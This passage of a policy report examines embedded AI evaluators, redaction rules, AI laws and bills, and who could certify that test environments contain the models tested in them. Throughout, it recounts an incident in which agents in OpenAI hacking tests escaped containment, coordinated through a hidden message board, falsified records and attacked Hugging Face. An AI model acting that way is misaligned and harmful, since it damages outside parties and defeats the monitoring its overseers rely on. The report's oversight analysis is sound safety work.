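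| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Unclear | OpenAI can ask for both, but can't redact a finding just for being unfavourable | None announced |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Misbehaviour in that run; later, probably, OpenAI's monitors | Donations, plus free use of models | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | None announced |
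| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No payment; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models | None; can take disputes to a board committee |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings | Monitoring and debugging of training | Unclear | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | None announced |

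Goodfire's role is the least like an inspector's, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the choice of evaluators but finds that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

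Much of the criticism is about evaluators' access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo's agreement requires the team to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

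Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If a member of the on-call staff had told Apollo in June about the alarm and the decision to let the run continue, Apollo could have published this only after getting OpenAI's confirmation or finding the records itself. The rule protects against gossip and honest mistakes, and Apollo can report any refusal to confirm. But an employee can't raise a concern quietly if Apollo has to tell OpenAI first.

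Transluce's agreement lets it study at least one internal-only model but publish results only about released ones. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal-only, so under these terms Transluce could not have told the public anything about it. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. That could still lead OpenAI to act, but outsiders would have to trust the committee.

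Apollo Research and Transluce both secured the right to describe the limits of their work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions. METR made similar disclosures in its August report on OpenAI, so readers know how little of OpenAI's security it could examine.

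### Is anyone checking the test environments?

At OpenAI, none of the four announced scopes covers the security of the test environments. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, not whether the machines running them can reach the internet. METR's planned work on monitors comes closest, because a monitor can stop a run that has exceeded its limits, but a good monitor doesn't show that the test environment is secure.

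Anthropic's arrangement with METR leaves more room for such a check. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to verify that it is keeping its safety commitments, and in August it promised to require outside testers to verify their network configuration before every evaluation. METR could ask for the records of those checks or watch some of them. But so far, the assessments METR has published under the new arrangement cover other subjects.

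Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer. This approach would suit containment, because a developer could claim that no machine in a test had a route to the internet, and an evaluator with access to the network could try to find one.

A short visit might miss the relevant period, though. At OpenAI, the trouble with the shared package service began on May 8, and the company connected it to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20. A six-week visit beginning on May 12 would have ended on June 23, three days before agents took administrator control of the service. A team noticed the message board in late May, during that visit, but the evaluator would have learned of it only if someone had mentioned it or the evaluation had covered the right log.

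Embedded evaluators also create a security risk, because an attacker who broke into their systems might reach the developer's secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents in the first half of the year. In March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. METR also runs its own evaluations, and its initial scan found no evidence that an agent had attacked a third party during them. As of August 31 that finding was also self-certified, although METR had promised a more detailed account.

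### The November assessment

The first published test of the new kind of access came on November 5, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

Readers know this only because METR had negotiated the right to tell them. Under the risk assessment approach it published on October 14, METR can disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. In November, it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

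This rule makes a misleading report less likely. Without it, a company could delete the evidence behind an alarming conclusion and make the conclusion look like a guess. The rule lets readers know that METR has seen more than it can show, but they still can't judge whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. That matters here because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together.

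Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the best evidence that AI is accelerating a company's research will often reveal how the company is doing it. The most alarming evidence is therefore also likely to be the most commercially sensitive, and a company redacting in good faith could still remove most of what would worry the public.

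Greater access may have contributed to the redactions, because evaluators who see more confidential information can include more of it in their report. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic and colleagues had published their review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, although the older terms let the company veto the whole review or redact any part of it. That review was based only on the risk report, while the November assessment drew on extensive internal data.

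The public still learned things from the assessment that it would not otherwise have known. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean well below two.

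A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a disagreement that Anthropic had to let appear.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Outsiders will find it hard to build on the assessment, because nobody outside Anthropic can repeat it when most of the key evidence is missing. Findings about containment might be easier to publish, because whether a test machine could reach the internet is rarely a trade secret, though the network details could help an attacker.

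### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, because regulators' staff sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. In the United States, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, have long worked inside the largest banks.

The comparison holds in part. Embedded evaluators, like resident examiners, can follow how decisions develop, question the people who make them, and notice when practice departs from policy. Both also risk coming to see the company as its staff do, and working on site doesn't guarantee that they notice a problem. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades by one of its units while federal examiners were working inside the bank.

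The largest difference between bank examiners and METR is legal authority. A bank can't send its examiners away, and the law lets them inspect all its affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency can fine the bank, order it to stop an unsafe practice or remove executives. Banks pay for the examinations through compulsory fees, so a bank can't save money by choosing a gentler examiner. METR has none of these powers at Anthropic. It is there because Anthropic invited it, and the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House doesn't give it the power to inspect.

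Unlike bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential, METR can publish its conclusions. But METR has to persuade other people to act, whereas a bank examiner's agency can act on evidence that the public never sees. Redactions therefore weaken METR much more than confidentiality weakens a bank examiner.

For containment, the most serious limit on embedded evaluators may be that they cannot stop a test. An embedded evaluator who had seen OpenAI's agents on the internet on July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face, could have warned the company but not ended the run. A warning might have been enough, though OpenAI's own staff had traced an alarm to the same kind of test eleven days earlier and let it continue.

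### Gyges's criticism of METR

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, rejects the comparison with banking altogether. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges adds that presenting METR as a check looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

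METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if the legal standards for auditors applied, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

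Money is less of a problem, because METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and so doesn't need fees from developers. But according to its website, AI companies give it access and free model use for its evaluations, research and engineering. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. METR could pay for released models from its own budget, but it can't buy access to unreleased ones.

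METR's record is the best reply to the charge about social ties. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research, and found the evidence too weak to support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access, so the criticism doesn't seem to have ended their relationship.

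This record is encouraging but has an important limit. In both May and November, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning or wording but agreed that the risk was low. METR did not tell the company in either review that a model was too dangerous to keep using. A company would have most reason to resist that finding, and friends would find it hardest to deliver.

Cotra argues for making the evidence public, because safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. This would also answer much of Gyges's concern, because it would matter less who the evaluators' friends were if readers could check the evidence. The November redactions instead left readers relying on METR's judgement for the most important points.

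The number of staff matters more for some tasks than for others. Six people can't follow everything a large AI company does, and they would have to rely on AI models to read thousands of transcripts, as METR did at OpenAI. But they could check whether a sample of test environments was sealed, and publish how many they checked.

Anthropic can still end its arrangement with METR, so the objection about revocability remains. Its public commitment gives it some reason not to, since people would notice if it expelled METR after a critical report. Short pilots offer less protection. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. If that assessment never took place, outsiders might not be able to tell whether an unwelcome finding was the reason.

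## Who could certify a test environment, and does any law require it?

The main laws on advanced AI, in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, do not require anyone to certify that a test environment can contain the model being tested. Illinois comes closest, because from 2028 it will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the developer followed its own safety plan, but that plan might not mention the test environment.

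### What the laws ask for

The governor of Illinois signed the law on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of this kind. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

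The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signature, requires the audit for developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. These rules exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer. They don't expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services or seeking to be hired again the next year, and it is unclear how they would apply to Accenture, which is investing alongside Anthropic.

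The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, though the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law's requirements for safety frameworks, describe any important deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report. The developer then has 30 days to publish it and must describe and justify any redactions.

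A safety framework has to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the security of model weights, the response to serious incidents, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The test environment is not one of them. An auditor can therefore hold a developer to checking the network before every hacking test only if the developer promised to do so in its framework.

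The law also focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of that and might not even have been reportable. Loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls is reportable even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI's agents falsified records during a test of hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the incident was reportable.

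Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires outside audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Both rely on developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents. California's law requires the framework to cover internal use of models. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

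The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure from attack. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's code of practice, which commits it to giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code also calls for qualified, independent external evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a developer has looked for them and found none. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. But all these evaluations test the model, and whoever runs them needs a secure environment. More outside testing could therefore mean more environments like the one Irregular built, with nobody assigned to check them.

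| | Outside check | Who counts as independent | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No audit required | No audit, so no rule for auditors | Only if the developer's framework includes it |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | No audit, so no rule for auditors | Only if the developer's framework includes it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | No financial interest either way; pay not tied to the result | Only if the developer's framework includes it |
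| EU AI Act and code | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can also evaluate | Qualified evaluators independent of the developer | General security duties, but no certificate |

### A voluntary accord and an exemption for tests

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer to the subject than any of these laws, but it is voluntary. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: the company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee oversees everyone.

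The accord's first layer includes preventing models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways. The outside auditor is supposed to assess whether that layer works, so a company that took the accord seriously would have an outsider examine containment. But the accord is only two pages long and leaves the standards for later meetings among the companies. It creates no legal requirement. President Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the accord's terms similarly.

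Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If the board received the outside auditors' reports, the auditors would answer to somebody other than the company that hired them.

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would give the government powers over an out-of-control model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so and send inspectors to confirm that they had. The department could also subpoena documents and testimony, and a company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

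But the bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an event identical to the Hugging Face break-in would not appear to trigger the emergency powers, even though the sponsors had cited that break-in as a reason for the bill. A likely explanation, from the newsletter article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, is that the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face told anyone it had been attacked.

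The government could argue that the exemption does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI could reply that its agents were still taking a structured test when they broke in, and the bill does not define "other structured testing". OpenAI's reading seems closer to the bill's wording.

Some exemption makes sense, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and should not have to report every simulated attack. Congress could limit the exemption to events whose effects stay inside the test boundary. Without that limit, the bill would work against one of its aims, which Rep. Lieu's office describes as preserving forensic records so that people learn from failures.

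### Five possible certifiers

A certifier needs the skill to find a way out of the environment, enough access to look for one, and no strong reason to overlook one. The power to stop a test also helps. The table compares five kinds of organisation that could certify a test environment.

| | Skill | Access | Funding | Main conflict of interest | Power to stop a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute, such as AISI | Hacking tests and model behaviour | By agreement | Taxes | Runs similar tests itself | Only its own tests |
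| Accredited private auditor | Records and internal controls | Legal right in Illinois from 2028 | The developer's fees | Wants the next contract | None |
| Nonprofit evaluator, such as METR | Model behaviour and transcripts | By agreement | Donations, often with free use of models | Needs continued access | None |
| Security firm | Breaking into networks | Whatever the client allows | The developer's fees | Works for the client | Only if the contract grants it |
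| Accident investigator with legal powers | Reconstructing failures; would need AI expertise | Compulsory | Taxes | Few, if separate from regulators and testers | Depends on the law |

The private auditor has the strongest right of access but the least relevant skill. An accounting firm can check whether a company followed a procedure, and OpenAI's problems included a procedural failure, the decision to let a test continue after the June 27 alarm. But an auditor would probably not have found an unknown flaw in the package service. Security firms routinely look for such flaws, but they usually work for the company that owns the network, and that company decides how much of the result to publish. Skill is also not enough, since Irregular didn't notice that its own environment was connected to the internet.

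Nonprofit evaluators are the best placed of the five to judge what a model will do when it finds an opening, but they depend on developers for access and sometimes for tools. METR needed a version of OpenAI's model without the usual filters to study OpenAI's transcripts. Hugging Face had the same problem when Claude models refused to analyse its attack logs, which were full of live attack commands. Its security team instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with openly available weights, on its own machines. A certifier could do the same to keep its tools and the logs out of the developer's hands, although an open model may miss things that the best closed ones would catch.

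An accident investigator would have the least to do until a failure happened, when its position would be the strongest. Even a strong investigator may not be able to stop operations. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, can't ground an aircraft and leaves that to the Federal Aviation Administration. An AI accident investigator would also need a regulator that could act on its findings.

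### AISI as tester and judge

A government institute seems the natural choice, since it has technical staff and nothing to sell. AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators can also bring national security expertise. For containment, that could include knowledge of how well-resourced attackers get through commercial software.

AISI would have difficulty acting as a certifier because it runs the same kind of test it would be certifying. Its agents went out of bounds four days after OpenAI's disclosure. If it had been certifying other people's environments that month, it would either have approved an arrangement like its own or have held developers to a standard it did not meet. In October AISI also set out which technical practices it thinks AI developers most urgently need. It could end up helping to write the rules, testing models under them and judging whether other testers had complied.

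AISI could still examine OpenAI's environment, and having been through an incident may make it a better examiner. But somebody else should certify AISI's own environments. Another country's institute could do it, but if the institutes all certified one another, each would have a reason to be lenient. Congress dealt with a similar problem in transport by separating the accident investigators from the Department of Transportation in 1975, so that they could criticise the department's own agencies.

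One possible certifier within the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models that developers submit voluntarily. After the programme began, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what testing standards CAISI would use. In June, Trump ordered officials to prepare a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. They finished it by the August 1 deadline, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not say whether it would publish it. Outsiders can't interpret a certificate if they don't know which standard the certifier applied.

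### Licences, assurance levels and accreditation

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed proposal for outside checking. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin put the bill forward on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would require a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The largest developers would also face ongoing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. This second requirement would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

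The compliance auditor would check whether a developer followed its framework, while an IVO would also check whether the framework was good enough. The IVO could demand access to staff and systems as well as documents, so it could inspect the test network instead of only reading a description of it. It would have to report to the government and the developer simultaneously at least every six months, and disclose any important limit on its access. A responsible official would sign to confirm that each report was accurate and left out nothing material.

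The bill tries to discourage lenient assessments. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It could lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be less safe than required, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But the bill would also protect a licensed IVO from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed. That may be necessary to get anyone to take the job, since no small organisation could pay for a billion-dollar disaster, but it would remove one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

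It is unclear how far the bill covers containment. It would count any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, whereas Illinois requires an injury, and the government could then order an extra assessment. It has no general exemption for events during tests. But the bill does not define loss of control, and the IVO's main task is to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. A developer could meet that standard even if its test environment occasionally let a model break into a small company.

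The bill is also far from becoming law. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, including one that would require outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, the nonprofit behind the auditing proposals of Brundage and colleagues, instead proposes assurance levels, which rate how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. This would help with a common confusion, because two auditors could both report that a test was contained when one had read the developer's documents and the other had spent months attacking the network. An assurance level doesn't identify the boundary the auditor examined, so the certificate has to state that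 separately.

In other fields, accreditation bodies use the international standard ISO/IEC 17025 to check whether a testing laboratory is competent and impartial, and they accredit it only for listed kinds of test. A similar scheme for AI could accredit an organisation to run hacking tests on models up to a stated level of ability, and require a new review before it tested a more capable model. None of the laws, bills or assurance levels described above creates such a scheme. An auditor may examine containment as part of a wider job, but there is no certificate for containment itself.

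### What could anyone have signed in July?

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, 2026, after two days of repairs to its package service, and disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on July 21. The table gives the most useful statement about the test environment that each of the five candidates could truthfully have signed if they had been working inside OpenAI with full access on both dates.

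| | July 7, when tests resumed | July 21, the day of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | We attacked the repaired environment for a stated time, with these results | Containment failed; we have not yet tested a replacement |
| Private auditor | OpenAI made the repairs it recorded | OpenAI's staff did not act on the June 27 alarm |
| Nonprofit evaluator | In earlier runs, agents left messages for one another and looked for ways out | The transcripts we have read show agents attacking Hugging Face; we have not read them all |
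| Security firm | The known weaknesses are closed, but the package service still connects to the internet | We have disabled the accounts and routes we found; there may be others |
| Accident investigator | Agents broke into a server, and nobody has explained why | Records from both companies confirm the attack; we are preserving the evidence |

All five statements for July 7 could have been true, and agents were on the public internet again the next day. The auditor's statement would have been the most reassuring and the least informative, because the repairs were real but did not address what the agents were trying to do. The nonprofit's and the investigator's statements would have given OpenAI a reason to wait. Either of these certifiers might also have told the leaders who handled the repair about the message board, if it had found the board in two days, which OpenAI's own responders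 failed to do.

None of the five could have certified that containment would hold. The security firm, for example, could have shown that the old routes were closed, but not that the package service had no other flaw. On July 9, a day after agents had first got back onto the internet, an agent used such a flaw to get past OpenAI's network controls.

By July 21 everyone could have agreed that containment had failed. The useful question was whether the danger was over, and nobody could truthfully have certified that it was, because OpenAI was still finding and shutting down related models eight days later.

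### What a usable certificate would state

A certificate for July 7 would have been useful if it had shown the remaining risks to the person deciding whether to restart. An honest certifier could have written the entries below from what people at OpenAI had already seen.

| Item | Entry for July 7 |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model, by version, with cyber classifiers off; the research model was trained to be persistent and to work with other agents |
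| Dates | Inspected July 5 and 6; valid for tests starting July 7 |
| Boundary | Agents may affect only their own containers and assigned targets, and may reach the internet only to obtain packages through the shared service |
| Attacks tried | The routes used before July 5, now blocked; any further attempts, with the attacker, the time spent and the result |
| Assumptions | The package service has no unknown flaw; agents cannot use it to communicate; staff will stop a run after an unexplained alarm |
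| Unresolved | Why agents broke into the service, and whether they will try again |
| Expiry | A new model, a changed setting, an unexplained alarm or seven days, whichever comes first |

The model entry matters because an environment that contains one model may not contain the next. A certificate that named only "OpenAI's models" would not have distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from the research model, which caused most of the damage.

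The certified boundary has to include whatever the agents can reach indirectly. A certificate saying that the test machines had no direct internet connection would have been accurate, but it would have misled almost everyone who read it.

Listing the attacks tried stops readers from mistaking a short inspection for a thorough one. If 300 escape attempts all fail, the escape rate could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. A certifier with two days therefore has to rely mostly on the design of the boundary, which means relying on assumptions.

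*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that evaluations used for regulation should make their assumptions explicit. Stating the assumptions might alone have changed the decision in this case. Those about communication and alarms had already failed at OpenAI, so a certifier who had to write them down would have had to ask for evidence that both problems were fixed. The assumption about unknown flaws was harder to check, but a reader could have seen that one undiscovered flaw in one commercial product would be enough to let agents out.

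The certifier should also record what it was not allowed to see, as the FRONTIER Act would require of an IVO. If OpenAI had withheld the June transcripts, for example, readers would need to know that the certifier had judged the network without knowing how the agents behaved on it.

A certificate needs to expire automatically, because a person may take too long to withdraw it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have seven days to report that an earlier finding was no longer valid. If an IVO had learned on July 8 that agents were on the internet, its report could have arrived as late as July 15, two days after Hugging Face had shut them out. A certificate could instead lapse as soon as equipment outside the agents' control recorded a connection to an address not on the approved list, and the tester could agree in advance to stop every run when that happened. In July, this arrangement could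 have ended the test three days before the attack on Hugging Face began.
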